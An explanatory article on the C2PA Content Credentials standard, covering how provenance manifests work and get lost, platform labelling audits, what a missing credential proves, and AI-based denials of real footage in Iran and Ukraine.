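# The debate over weak uptake of C2PA Content Credentials

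## How Content Credentials work and where they get lost

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry body that publishes a free technical standard, usually known by the same initials, for recording where a media file came from and how it was changed. The record, called a Content Credential, is a signed statement stored in a block of data (the manifest), either inside the image, video or audio file or in an online store. Version 1.0 of the standard appeared in December 2021 and version 2.4 in April 2026. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators now write credentials, but critics say that few files reach viewers with one, that few platforms show them, and that the lack of one proves nothing about a file. Much of that argument depends on what happens to a file between the device that made it and the viewer's screen.

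The Linux Foundation hosts C2PA as a non-profit project. Its steering committee includes Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic, and C2PA has more than 400 other members, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. Some of these companies build AI generators and some build cameras, and Google, Meta and Microsoft also own large platforms where people post pictures.

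The standard has two aims, verifying real recordings and disclosing that content is AI-made. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, traces the first aim to a prototype for certifying that a news report or video had reached its audience untampered. The second came later. Each aim relies on different people to keep the credential attached. A photographer who wants to vouch for a picture will try to keep it, but someone passing off an AI image as real has every reason to remove it.

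### One photograph, from camera to feed

C2PA's explainer uses the example of a photojournalist who takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard. The camera builds a manifest in three layers. The bottom layer contains assertions, which are individual statements about the file, such as the camera model, perhaps the location, a thumbnail, and the fact that the camera created the picture. The middle layer is the claim, which lists the assertions and a hash of each. The top layer is a digital signature over the claim.

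A hash is a short number that an algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from a string of bytes, and changing even one bit of the input changes the number. One of the assertions, which the standard calls a hard binding, contains a hash of the photograph, excluding certain bytes such as those of the manifest. This ties the manifest to that file. If a pixel is altered, the photograph no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. Similarly, an altered assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and an altered claim no longer matches the signature.

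The camera signs with a private key. A certificate authority issues the matching certificate, which is of the same general kind (X.509) that websites use to identify themselves to browsers. Anyone can create a key and sign with it, so a checker also needs to know which certificate authorities to trust. C2PA keeps a Trust List of these authorities. It froze an earlier, interim list on 1 January 2026 and now ties the official one to a conformance program for products. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026, about eleven months after the program opened.

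Next, the picture desk crops the photograph. This changes the file's bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard first checks the camera's manifest and records the result. It then keeps that manifest as an "ingredient" of a new one, which lists the crop and carries a new hash. A later checker can test only the newest hash against the file, and has to rely on the editing program's recorded check for the camera's manifest. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the history has a gap, and whoever signs next implicitly vouches for the missing step.

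Newsrooms may also break the chain on purpose, because a manifest can expose a source's location or the exact time of capture, and tools for redacting such details are still immature. IPTC therefore recommends that publishers strip all earlier manifests at publication and write a new one containing only what they are willing to attest to. Readers then get the newspaper's credential but nothing from the camera. Credentials can also be lost on the newspaper's website, because publishing systems produce several sizes of each image, each of which needs its own signature, and delivery networks may remove metadata unless someone configures them not to.

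Finally, a website, app or browser extension checks the file. According to Young and colleagues, the checker finds a signed manifest, confirms that the signature is good and that the signer's certificate traces to a trust list, then hashes the file and compares the result with the stored hash. C2PA's public checking tool labels a credential "valid" if it is intact but may come from an unlisted signer, and "trusted" if the signer is on the list.

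### What a valid credential establishes

A credential that passes every check shows who signed the file and that the protected parts have not changed since, but both findings need careful interpretation.

The signer of a Content Credential is typically a camera or an editing program, because the Trust List has covered hardware and software since version 2.0 of the standard, in January 2024. A newspaper that wants its own name in the record adds a second statement, signed with a separate identity certificate.

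A Content Credential's guarantee that a file has not changed since signing covers only the bytes included in the hash. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) altered the GPS location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone leaves that field out of the hash, and a conforming checker displayed the false location without a warning. C2PA's technical specification advises makers to include such metadata in the hash where possible, and it treats a location as the signer's statement only if the signer puts it in a signed assertion. That is reasonable in principle, but a viewer who sees all the information in one panel can't easily tell which lines the signature protects.

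A credential without a trusted timestamp also stops validating once the signing certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues show an image from an Arizona state pilot that validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

Content Credentials do not show whether the content is true, as C2PA's explainer states. The signature protects a statement from later alteration, even if the statement was false to begin with. A signed photograph of a staged scene passes verification. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that an AI image whose manifest declares a human author would also pass, provided someone with an accepted key had signed it. How easily an attacker can get a genuine camera to sign an image is a separate security problem.

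### Reading, keeping and displaying

When the newspaper posts its photograph to a social network, the network can read the manifest as the file arrives, keep the manifest in the copy it serves to users, and display the credential, or a notice based on it, next to the post. It can do any one of these without the others.

IPTC reports that when an uploaded file carries a manifest declaring AI generation, TikTok automatically labels the post as AI-made. LinkedIn reads the manifest and puts a small "cr" pin on the picture, which users can click to see the tool used and the certificate's owner. But the copy of the picture that LinkedIn shows has lost its manifest, so a user who saves it and loads it into an independent checker will find no Content Credentials.

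A platform can label a post and still strip its credential, because the label can be stored in the platform's database, while the manifest is stored in the file. Once the platform has read the declaration, it no longer needs the manifest to show the label. But the label stays behind when the picture moves to another site or into a private chat, so people who see it there get neither the label nor the credential. An AI label also gives viewers weaker evidence than a credential does, since it may be based on a credential, some other signal or the uploader's word, and viewers have to trust the platform's reading.

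Keeping the credential is difficult because platforms rarely serve the file they received. They shrink and recompress it to suit different screens and connections. The result may look identical, but its bytes have changed, so the stored hash no longer matches and a copy of the old manifest would fail its check. The picture desk's method would work if the platform acted as another editor and signed a new manifest that names the upload as the ingredient and lists the resizing. Version 2.3 of the standard added an action for proportional resizing. In a white paper answering common criticisms, C2PA (2025) describes the loss of credentials as common on social media, where the resized copies lack manifests declaring the change. Young and colleagues urge platforms to explore adding such manifests.

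California's AI Transparency Act divides platforms' duties in much the same way. According to Young and colleagues, from January 2027 large platforms must detect standard provenance data, retain it as far as technically feasible, and give users a way to see and inspect it. A platform that did what LinkedIn does today would meet the detection duty and at least part of the display duty, but would need to justify not retaining the data.

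### Why a file may have no credential

A checker that finds no manifest returns the same blank result for several quite different histories:

- The maker never signed the file. Signing is optional, and a great deal of equipment cannot do it. The first consumer camera with the feature, Leica's M11-P, went on sale only in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Young and colleagues expect most files to end in a blank result until the standard is more widespread.
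- Ordinary handling stripped the manifest. A screenshot will do it, as will an export from a program that drops metadata, a publishing system that resizes images, or an upload to many platforms. Nobody in the chain need have intended it.
- Someone removed it. This takes no skill, and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that a user can do it just before posting to a platform that checks for AI declarations. The motive may also be innocent, as with the newsroom protecting a source.
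- The file came from a generator that does not mark its output. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to what their systems make, but a person running an open generator (a model that users can download and alter) is under no technical compulsion to do so.

IPTC calls the data "removable by design". It argues that many tools remove metadata for legitimate reasons and that forcing it to persist could harm compatibility and users' control. As a result, when a file has no credentials, a viewer can't tell from their absence whether they were removed or never added, and people disagree about what the viewer should infer.

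### Finding the way back to a stored manifest

C2PA offers a way to recover a credential that a file has lost. The signer puts a copy of the manifest in an online store, and software can find that copy using the picture itself rather than the bytes of the file. The standard calls this link a soft binding, and it can be either a watermark or a fingerprint.

A watermark is a signal in the pixels or sound that is too faint for people to notice. It carries a short identifier. Someone with a copy stripped of its manifest can run a detector to read the identifier, then use it to look up the manifest. An attacker could transfer the identifier to a different picture, which would then inherit someone else's history. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a defence from earlier work by Collomosse and Parsons. The signer stores in the manifest a list of numbers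 that a neural network computed from the original image, and the checker computes the same list from the copy. If the distance between the two lists exceeds a set radius R, the checker rejects the match. The network is trained to tolerate recompression and small crops but to be sensitive to changes in what the picture shows.

That list of numbers is a fingerprint, which a checker can also use on its own to search a registry. The checker computes the fingerprint from the stripped copy and looks for a near match. Nothing has to be added to the picture beforehand, so the method works on an existing archive. However, false matches become more likely as the registry grows. At a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, a search through ten million pictures would produce one false match on average. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review the results of any fingerprint search.

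Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested openly available versions of both methods in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. At that one-in-ten-million rate, the best fingerprint detected 75.5% of transformed images, and the best one with a licence permitting commercial use detected 65.0%. Among watermarks, the built-in detector of every version of TrustMark, an open system from Adobe, wrongly reported a watermark in between 5.9% and 15.3% of images that had none. The researchers propose that the checker test for the particular identifier it expects. When they ran watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered image copies, at least one method succeeded on 69%, so nearly a third could not be matched by either. That figure depends on the alterations they chose and on open models, so it is a poor guide to results on any particular social network. Adding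 a watermark also pushed one standard fingerprint, the ISCC code, past its matching threshold for 62.0% of images. A registry that took its fingerprints before watermarking would presumably miss many of those.

IPTC warns that TrustMark protects only against accidental loss, because its method is public and an attacker can reverse it. Secret methods are harder to defeat, but they split the lookup among different vendors. C2PA's list of approved methods held 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints in September 2026, and IPTC says the standard currently requires a checker to query the service behind every listed watermarking system. Neither kind of soft binding helps with a picture whose maker never created a manifest.

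Another difficulty is deciding what to tell the viewer once the lookup succeeds. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from the manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks. In 22 of them the file had lost its manifest, and they rated only two of those as high confidence. In both, the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash still matched the file. A copy that a platform has recompressed will fail that test, however faithful it looks. Collomosse and Parsons's design would accept such a copy if its fingerprint matched closely. Young and colleagues class it as low confidence, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint, and they advise against showing low-confidence results to the general public. Under their rule, a forensic investigator could use the watermark in the resized news photograph to find the right manifest, but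 an ordinary viewer would not be shown the result.

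## The view that the rollout has failed

Version 1.0 of the standard is five years old, and the owners of YouTube, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok have all joined C2PA. Critics who call the rollout a failure focus on what users of those networks see. They mostly test this by uploading AI-made files that carry a marker and checking the resulting posts.

### What happened to marked files

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the best-known of these tests. In October 2025 reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and checked that it carried a credential naming OpenAI as the issuer and generative AI as the method. They posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the credential, and seven gave no sign that the video was artificial. YouTube added a notice that read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention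 AI, but viewers had to click through to the description to see it.

Posting one video clip once to each platform isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, though the loss of the manifest on all eight is hard to attribute to chance. TikTok and LinkedIn fell short of a public commitment, having said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images, and Snapchat seems to have no tie to the standard at all.

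Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test around the same time. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own generator, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

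Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table combines its results with details that IPTC drew from the same audit.

| Platform | Share labelled | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Files from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google's |
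| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI; missed images from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed images from Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some images from Meta |

These scores depend heavily on the mix of test files. LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the output of two of the three companies, which would produce a score of about 67% if the companies had supplied roughly equal numbers of files. If Indicator had used only OpenAI's tools, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100%. The scores would presumably have been much lower with files from generators that leave no marker. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what share of the AI content in an ordinary feed is labelled.

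Indicator also counted AI labels, not displayed credentials, so a platform could get a perfect score without showing anyone a credential.

Young and colleagues come closer to testing display. On 17 February 2026 they made a picture with Microsoft Designer, which attached a credential, and they show how it appeared on five platforms. LinkedIn added the "cr" pin automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the screenshots show an AI label that the uploader had opted into. The comparison illustrates how displays vary, but it is a weak test of detection because it doesn't show what those four platforms would have done if the uploader had not opted in. It was also a favourable case for LinkedIn, since Microsoft owns both LinkedIn and the tool that made the picture.

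IPTC's Metawatch project crawls websites, apparently mostly news sites, and checks a sample of their images for manifests. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the run of 1 July 2026 found 15 manifests in 6,845 images, or 0.22%. OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own website. No camera maker or newspaper had signed any, although the standard grew out of an effort to vouch for news. One of the 15 no longer matched its hash, and another had an expired certificate.

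The crawler found only four manifests in mid-May, but numbers this small can't establish a trend. It also doesn't show why an image lacks a manifest, and it misses manifests kept only in an online repository. Like the upload tests, it doesn't draw a random sample of what people see, so it can't be used to estimate coverage. It does show that someone checking pictures on these websites would rarely have found a manifest.

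### Why platforms miss them

Much of the trouble has a technical cause. IPTC's Digital Source Type vocabulary has standard terms for how a picture was made, and an AI company can put the term for AI-made content in either of two places. OpenAI and Google put it inside the C2PA manifest, while Meta AI puts it in ordinary photo metadata, which is unsigned. IPTC infers from the audit results that Instagram reads only the ordinary metadata, LinkedIn reads only the manifest, and Pinterest reads both. Pinterest still missed Google's files because Google and OpenAI follow different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest handles only OpenAI's simpler form.

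IPTC recommends that generators write the term in both places. This easy fix would probably have raised several of the March scores without any platform changing its software.

Accounts of how Instagram labels AI content conflict. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* describes the platform's automatic "AI info" label as relying largely on provenance signals in the file, including C2PA credentials. But Instagram acted on few of the credentials in the files Indicator posted, if it reads credentials at all. The device used to upload may be part of the explanation, since Indicator found that it also affected the outcome.

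Companies this size appear to have the means to do all of this, and several people Indicator interviewed blame priorities. Hany Farid, a UC Berkeley professor who co-founded a deepfake detection firm, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA immediately and need only the will. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, conceded in the 2025 audit that display was inconsistent. He said many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute that audit's findings and called AI labelling a work in progress.

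The platforms have one good reason for caution. In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label, which appeared on genuine photographs that people had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info" within weeks (Rijo 2026, *AI disclosure label*). Reading the marker correctly was not enough, because Meta applied the same label to small AI edits and wholly artificial scenes.

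For real photographs, the bottleneck comes earlier. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, from June 2025, describes two weeks of using a browser extension from the software company Digimarc that displays credentials on web pages. The extension worked but was "mostly useless" because hardly any published photographs carried a credential. PetaPixel had asked every camera manufacturer about the delay. The manufacturers were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it.

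PetaPixel also blames the standard's promoters for shifting from proving that photographs are real to marking AI output. Its example is Samsung's Galaxy S25, which attached a credential to a picture only if the user had edited it with AI. PetaPixel gives its impression without a count, but the Metawatch figures from a year later fit that impression well.

Jess Weatherbed, a reporter at The Verge, judges the scheme by whether it catches fakes. In *It's make or break time for AI labeling systems*, Weatherbed (2026) reports rarely seeing C2PA used successfully to verify AI fakery in practice, but recalls several cases in which fact-checkers cited SynthID, Google's watermark. This is one journalist's recollection, and exposing fakes is the task Content Credentials are least suited to, because they can be removed. A tally of debunkings would also leave out a newspaper that used credentials to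 confirm a genuine picture. Still, catching AI fakes is much of what the companies have promised the public, so it is fair to ask for examples.

Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance Assess* cites a commentary by the research institute RAND that warns against overpromising how much provenance systems can improve security. Displaying credentials better on social networks would not address this objection, which is about expectations.

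### The reply that the rollout is unfinished

Responding to The Washington Post, a spokesperson for Google, a C2PA member, said that adoption would take time, and Andrew Jenks, C2PA's chair, said that the industry must keep developing its approaches. This reply is persuasive only if there is progress.

Labelling improved somewhat between Indicator's two audits. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of the AI content in March 2026 than it had the previous autumn, and the best score rose from 55% to 67%. This is encouraging, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Indicator also found Google applying C2PA metadata more consistently. Google had announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that images from its Nano Banana Pro model would carry the metadata. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from generators marking content more consistently,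 with no change in what platforms read. The mix of files may also have differed between the audits, and the March results show how much the mix can affect a score.

The conformance program is a second sign of movement. It assesses whether products that create credentials, products that check them, and the certificate authorities that vouch for signers meet published requirements. By May 2026, 54 products had passed and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and C2PA warns of a queue. Shared testing ought to reduce incompatibilities such as Pinterest's failure to read Google's manifests.

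The number of conforming products measures supply, though, and doesn't show whether social networks keep or display the credentials those products write. There is also a gap between that number and the more than 6,000 members and affiliates that C2PA said in February 2026 had live applications of Content Credentials. The conformance program was then only eight months old, which explains part of the gap. Products outside the program can still declare that they meet the specification, and C2PA advises buyers to ask vendors for a demonstration.

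TikTok's recent record supports both sides. In May 2024 it became the first video platform to read credentials and label uploads automatically, according to Rijo, yet it missed the Post's Sora clip 17 months later. In July 2026 it moved from general member of C2PA to the steering committee. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok has marked over 3 billion videos as AI-made, using credentials, creators' own labels and watermarks. The total does not separate the three methods, so it does not show how many labels came from credentials. A committee seat does not guarantee performance either, since Meta took one in September 2024 and Instagram came last in Indicator's audit 18 months later.

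Google's plan to build checking into Search and Chrome may matter more, because users would no longer depend on each platform's display. On 19 May 2026 Google made SynthID checks available in Search and promised them for Chrome within weeks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings AI Content Verification To Search*. Checks for Content Credentials were to start in the Gemini app and reach Search and Chrome "over the coming months", according to the marketing blog EasyInsights. Google used the same phrase in September 2024, when its *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* promised that people would be able to see C2PA information about images in Search.

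Weatherbed suggests that a browser check could be a workaround for websites that do not show the data themselves. The check can read Content Credentials only if the website has kept the manifest, and all eight platforms in the Post's test had deleted it. It could be useful immediately on a news site that preserves its files, but on social networks it will probably rely mostly on the watermark, especially now that OpenAI has begun adding SynthID to its images alongside C2PA metadata.

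Google announced at the same event that Meta's Instagram will use C2PA metadata to tag pictures taken with a camera. The tags would give photographers and camera makers a reason to stop waiting for each other, because capture credentials would then have a large audience. When Weatherbed wrote, Meta had not answered questions about which cameras it would support or what the tag would look like.

### What the law asks of platforms

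So far most of this has been voluntary. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the March results confirm that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect, retain and show provenance data. The information must be "conspicuously available", according to The Washington Post. A notice like the one YouTube put in the video's description could be challenged as not conspicuous enough. Platforms that read only one of the two places where generators write the AI term might also fall short, depending on what regulators accept as standard data. The duty to retain the data is the most open to dispute because it applies only where retention is technically feasible, and platforms and critics may disagree over whether it is feasible to sign a new manifest for every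 resized copy.

The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, are aimed at the companies that build AI systems and at those who publish the results. Rijo reports that, according to a guide from the trade body IAB Austria, the duty in advertising usually falls on the agency, and neither C2PA metadata nor a SynthID watermark counts as the visible label that a qualifying ad needs. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce systemic risks, but it does not require them to preserve Content Credentials. European rules should therefore lead to markers in more files, but they do not require social networks to keep them.

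Platforms are expanding AI labels by other means. X has begun testing automatic detection and tagging of posts that may be AI-made (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). On 2 December 2026, Instagram said that it would stop recommending realistic AI posts whose creators fail to label them. It admitted that its systems will make mistakes and offered creators a review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Indicator's March audit appears to be the latest of its kind, so the effect of these changes is still unmeasured. A new audit that counted only labels might find a large improvement even if platforms were still deleting every credential on upload.

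## The view that a missing credential proves nothing

Even if every social network began keeping credentials tomorrow, people would still see files without them for years, because so many phones and cameras don't add them and so many archived files lack them. Some critics say viewers can learn nothing from a missing credential, while others worry that viewers will read too much into it and dismiss real footage. Simple arithmetic can test the first claim, but the second depends on how people behave, and there is less evidence about that.

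### What a missing credential is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 images are real and 100 are fake. Suppose also that no fake carries a capture credential, which a camera or phone signs when it takes a picture. A viewer who finds no capture credential on an image can rule out every real image that has one. The chance that the image is fake therefore depends on coverage, the share of real images that reach viewers with a readable capture credential.

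| Coverage of real images | Real images without a credential | Fakes without a credential | Chance that an image without one is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 898 | 100 | 10.02% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

The 0.22% figure comes from IPTC's July 2026 crawl, which counted manifests of every kind, so it overstates how common capture credentials are. Even at that rate, finding no credential raises the chance of a fake only from 10% to 10.02%, which is no practical help.

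A missing credential multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 1/(1 − c), where c is coverage. The odds start at 1 to 9. Coverage of 50% doubles them to 2 to 9, and coverage of 95% raises them twentyfold, to 20 to 9. An image without a credential is more likely to be fake than real only when coverage passes about 89%. Even at 95% coverage, 31% of the images without a credential (45 of 145) are real.

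The answer also depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 1% of images were fake, then at 95% coverage an image without a credential would have a 17% chance of being fake.

The example makes a missing credential look more informative than it would probably be in practice. Some fakes would carry a valid capture credential, for instance if someone photographed a screen with a camera that signs its pictures. Coverage would also vary between groups. A news agency might sign nearly all its pictures, while hardly anyone in a particular town might own a phone that can sign. If a viewer has good independent reason to think that a picture came from that town, the relevant coverage is close to zero, and the missing credential is almost no evidence that the picture is fake.

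Unlike a missing credential, a missing AI label is evidence that a post is real, because platforms put these labels on fakes. If half of all posts were fake and platforms labelled a third of the fakes, roughly the share in Indicator's 2025 audit, then 1,000 posts would include 500 real posts, 167 labelled fakes and 333 unlabelled fakes. An unlabelled post would have a 40% chance of being fake, compared with 50% for all posts.

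A missing label should reassure viewers a little, but probably even less for the posts that matter most. Deceivers have the most reason to remove the marker, so platforms will presumably label fewer than a third of deceivers' fakes. Better labelling might even make the remaining fakes more convincing. If platforms labelled 95% of fakes, under 5% of unlabelled posts would be fake, and viewers who had learned to trust unlabelled posts would be more easily fooled by those few fakes.

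### C2PA's advice and its critics

While few pictures carry capture credentials, a missing one is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. If most pictures come to carry them, a missing credential will be some evidence on average, but suspicion will also fall on people with older phones, people whose platforms strip manifests, and people who switched signing off for their own safety. These people would have taken the 45 real pictures in the bottom row of the table.

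In its July 2026 deployment guidance, C2PA advises organisations to "treat content with missing or invalid Content Credentials cautiously". It gives two explanations for a missing credential, a non-conformant tool or loss in handling, and neither implies deception. The advice also groups missing credentials with invalid ones, although an invalid credential, unlike a missing one, can show that somebody altered the file after signing.

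This advice can make sense inside one organisation, where a far larger share of files can carry credentials than on the open web, and C2PA wrote the guidance for businesses, governments and other organisations that want to adopt the standard. If a newspaper gives all its photographers cameras that sign their photos, it has reason to question an unsigned file from one of them. It would need to know how often its own systems lose credentials. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a Japanese technology column, lists measuring how often credentials survive as one of five tasks for broadcasters. But C2PA does not limit its advice to controlled settings, and the same guidance encourages organisations to let the public check files on their websites.

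Young and colleagues take a more careful position in their Microsoft study. They accept that secure provenance will not be possible in every case, and they ask the industry to work on display and media literacy so that people do not discredit authentic media that lacks it. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's chair, co-wrote the study.

WITNESS (2025), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, goes further in *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide*. It argues that a large share of online content will never have traceable provenance, partly because of old media and open-source AI tools. It also thinks universal provenance would be dangerous, because a government could require people to attach their identities to what they publish. WITNESS therefore wants society to prepare for a lasting split between content with verifiable provenance and content without. It fears that people will trust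 one journalist's picture over another's merely because the other lacked the right tools, and that courts will reject evidence of abuses because it lacks cryptographic metadata. It says nobody should automatically discredit content without provenance, or automatically trust content that has it.

An example in the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* suggests that even people who sign their pictures may face suspicion. An electoral researcher had used C2PA to sign media during an election observation mission. When the certificate was not on an accepted list, the software displayed a warning that the content's origin was "unknown", and the researcher expected such warnings to confuse viewers and cause distrust. The World Privacy Forum also found a camera maker that planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, through a separate licence. Its research ended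 in mid-2025, as C2PA's conformance program was opening, so the process for getting an accepted certificate is clearer now, though small organisations still have to go through it.

Some people will have good reasons not to sign at all. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment of possible harms that governments could use certificates issued to citizens to suppress speech or persecute journalists. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines this danger through scenarios involving journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers.

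While so few pictures carry credentials, a missing one gives a viewer almost no reason to be more suspicious than before. C2PA could reply that "cautiously" does not mean "as fake", and that people should be careful with any picture of unknown origin. That is true, but the reason for care is then the unknown origin rather than the missing credential.

### The liar's dividend

The concern about real footage is older than the standard. In *Deep Fakes*, law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that deepfakes bring to people who want to escape responsibility for things that really happened. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on tape can claim the tape is fake. They also foresaw that people might protect themselves against fakes by constantly recording their own lives, which would seriously harm privacy.

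*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether this kind of denial works. Across five survey experiments, 11,820 American adults read about real scandals involving four politicians. In two of the experiments, another 3,467 watched video of the scandals. Some participants then saw an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as fake news or a deepfake. Others saw an apology, a plain denial or no response.

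The false claims followed two strategies. One was to create uncertainty about what anyone could believe, as a Spanish foreign minister did in 2017 by saying there were fake photographs of police violence in Catalonia. The other was to blame political opponents and rally supporters.

Both strategies raised support for the politician among supporters of different parties when used against text reports. They worked better than apologising or staying silent, and at least as well as a plain denial. They mostly failed against video, although in one experiment the appeal to supporters helped discredit a filmed scandal.

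The result for video matters more here, but it may no longer hold. The article appeared in February 2024, before today's video generators. Most people had seen few convincing AI videos, so a politician who called a recording fake was asking voters to believe in something rare. The same claim would presumably sound more plausible now, but a new experiment would have to confirm that.

The false claims raised support for the politician without consistently reducing belief in the scandal, so some participants may have rallied to him or her while accepting that the story was true. Proof that a recording is genuine would not necessarily reduce their support. But the researchers also found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain, and a prominent, trusted credential might do something similar.

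### Denials from Iran and Ukraine

On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, most of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora said it was AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic. The Iranian state had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication.

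Defenders of that state had used the same tactic weeks earlier, during the January 2026 crackdown on protesters. According to Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026), they called videos fake, old or AI-generated even though independent investigators had verified the footage.

Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS described two more elaborate cases in On the Media's *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*. On 28 December 2025, somebody filmed a protester in Tehran sitting down in front of armed security forces on motorcycles. The video was genuine but blurred because it was zoomed in from a tall building. Somebody else apparently used an AI tool to clean up a still from it, and the tool merged two of the officers into one. The Israeli state's Persian-language account shared this version, and people began to call the whole scene an Israeli conspiracy.

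Two days later, an account that claimed to belong to an exiled opposition group posted a protest video that seemed to have chants for the monarchy dubbed in. The account called the video a forgery and posted what it said was the real footage. Alimardani traced the alleged forgery back to the same account and concluded that the account had made it. Pro-government accounts soon spread the forgery claim, although protesters really had been chanting for the former crown prince.

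Russia's state news agency TASS made a similar claim about Ukraine in December 2025. President Volodymyr Zelensky had recorded a video near the front-line city of Kupiansk, and TASS quoted a former Ukrainian security officer who said it was either filmed in advance or a deepfake. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads fakes about Zelensky’s visit to Kupiansk* found that the man offered no evidence. Ukrinform is a Ukrainian news agency, so it is not neutral, but Detector Media cites fact-checkers at StopFake who also rejected the claim that the video was staged. Detector Media also notes that many other sources documented the visit.

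These cases show that people now use AI as an excuse to reject genuine images and that any side in a conflict can do it, but not how many viewers believed the denials. Much of the evidence for the Iranian examples also comes from one researcher and her organisation.

### Whether a credential would have helped

The Minab photograph is the best case for credentials. Accusers said AI had made the picture, and a capture credential from a trusted camera maker would have been direct evidence that it came from a camera. An accuser could still have claimed that someone had tampered with the camera, but that is harder to argue than simply calling the picture AI-generated.

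Credentials are less useful against other accusations. TASS suggested that Zelensky filmed the video in advance. A trusted timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain moment, so it cannot rule out an earlier recording, and viewers would have to rely on the camera's own clock. A credential doesn't help at all against the accusation that people staged a scene.

A credential could even have made things worse in the case of the Tehran protester. If the AI tool had supported the standard, it would have attached an accurate record of an AI edit to the still, and a platform might have put an AI label on a picture of a real event. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attack for cases where somebody deliberately manipulates the signals to make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. They recommend that checking tools show which parts of a picture were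 edited and, where possible, thumbnails of its source material. With those, a viewer could have seen that the protester was in the original footage.

Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation has its effect before anyone disproves it. A manifest that a forensic investigator recovers from an online store a week later may satisfy a court, but it comes too late for most of the audience. To reach them sooner, the credential would have to appear beside the picture from the start, which social networks mostly do not allow.

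Credentials are often hardest to attach for the people who would gain most from them. During the January crackdown, guards at Iranian checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone with protest footage. WITNESS received photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz that showed only the ground, because it was too dangerous to raise the phone higher. Much of the footage that got out reached the public through an anonymous social media account, and uploading it would probably have stripped any credentials. Alimardani and Rigot want companies to build credentials into capture and editing by default and to preserve them on platforms. But they put the safety of witnesses first, and recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let people control the identifying data attached to their evidence.

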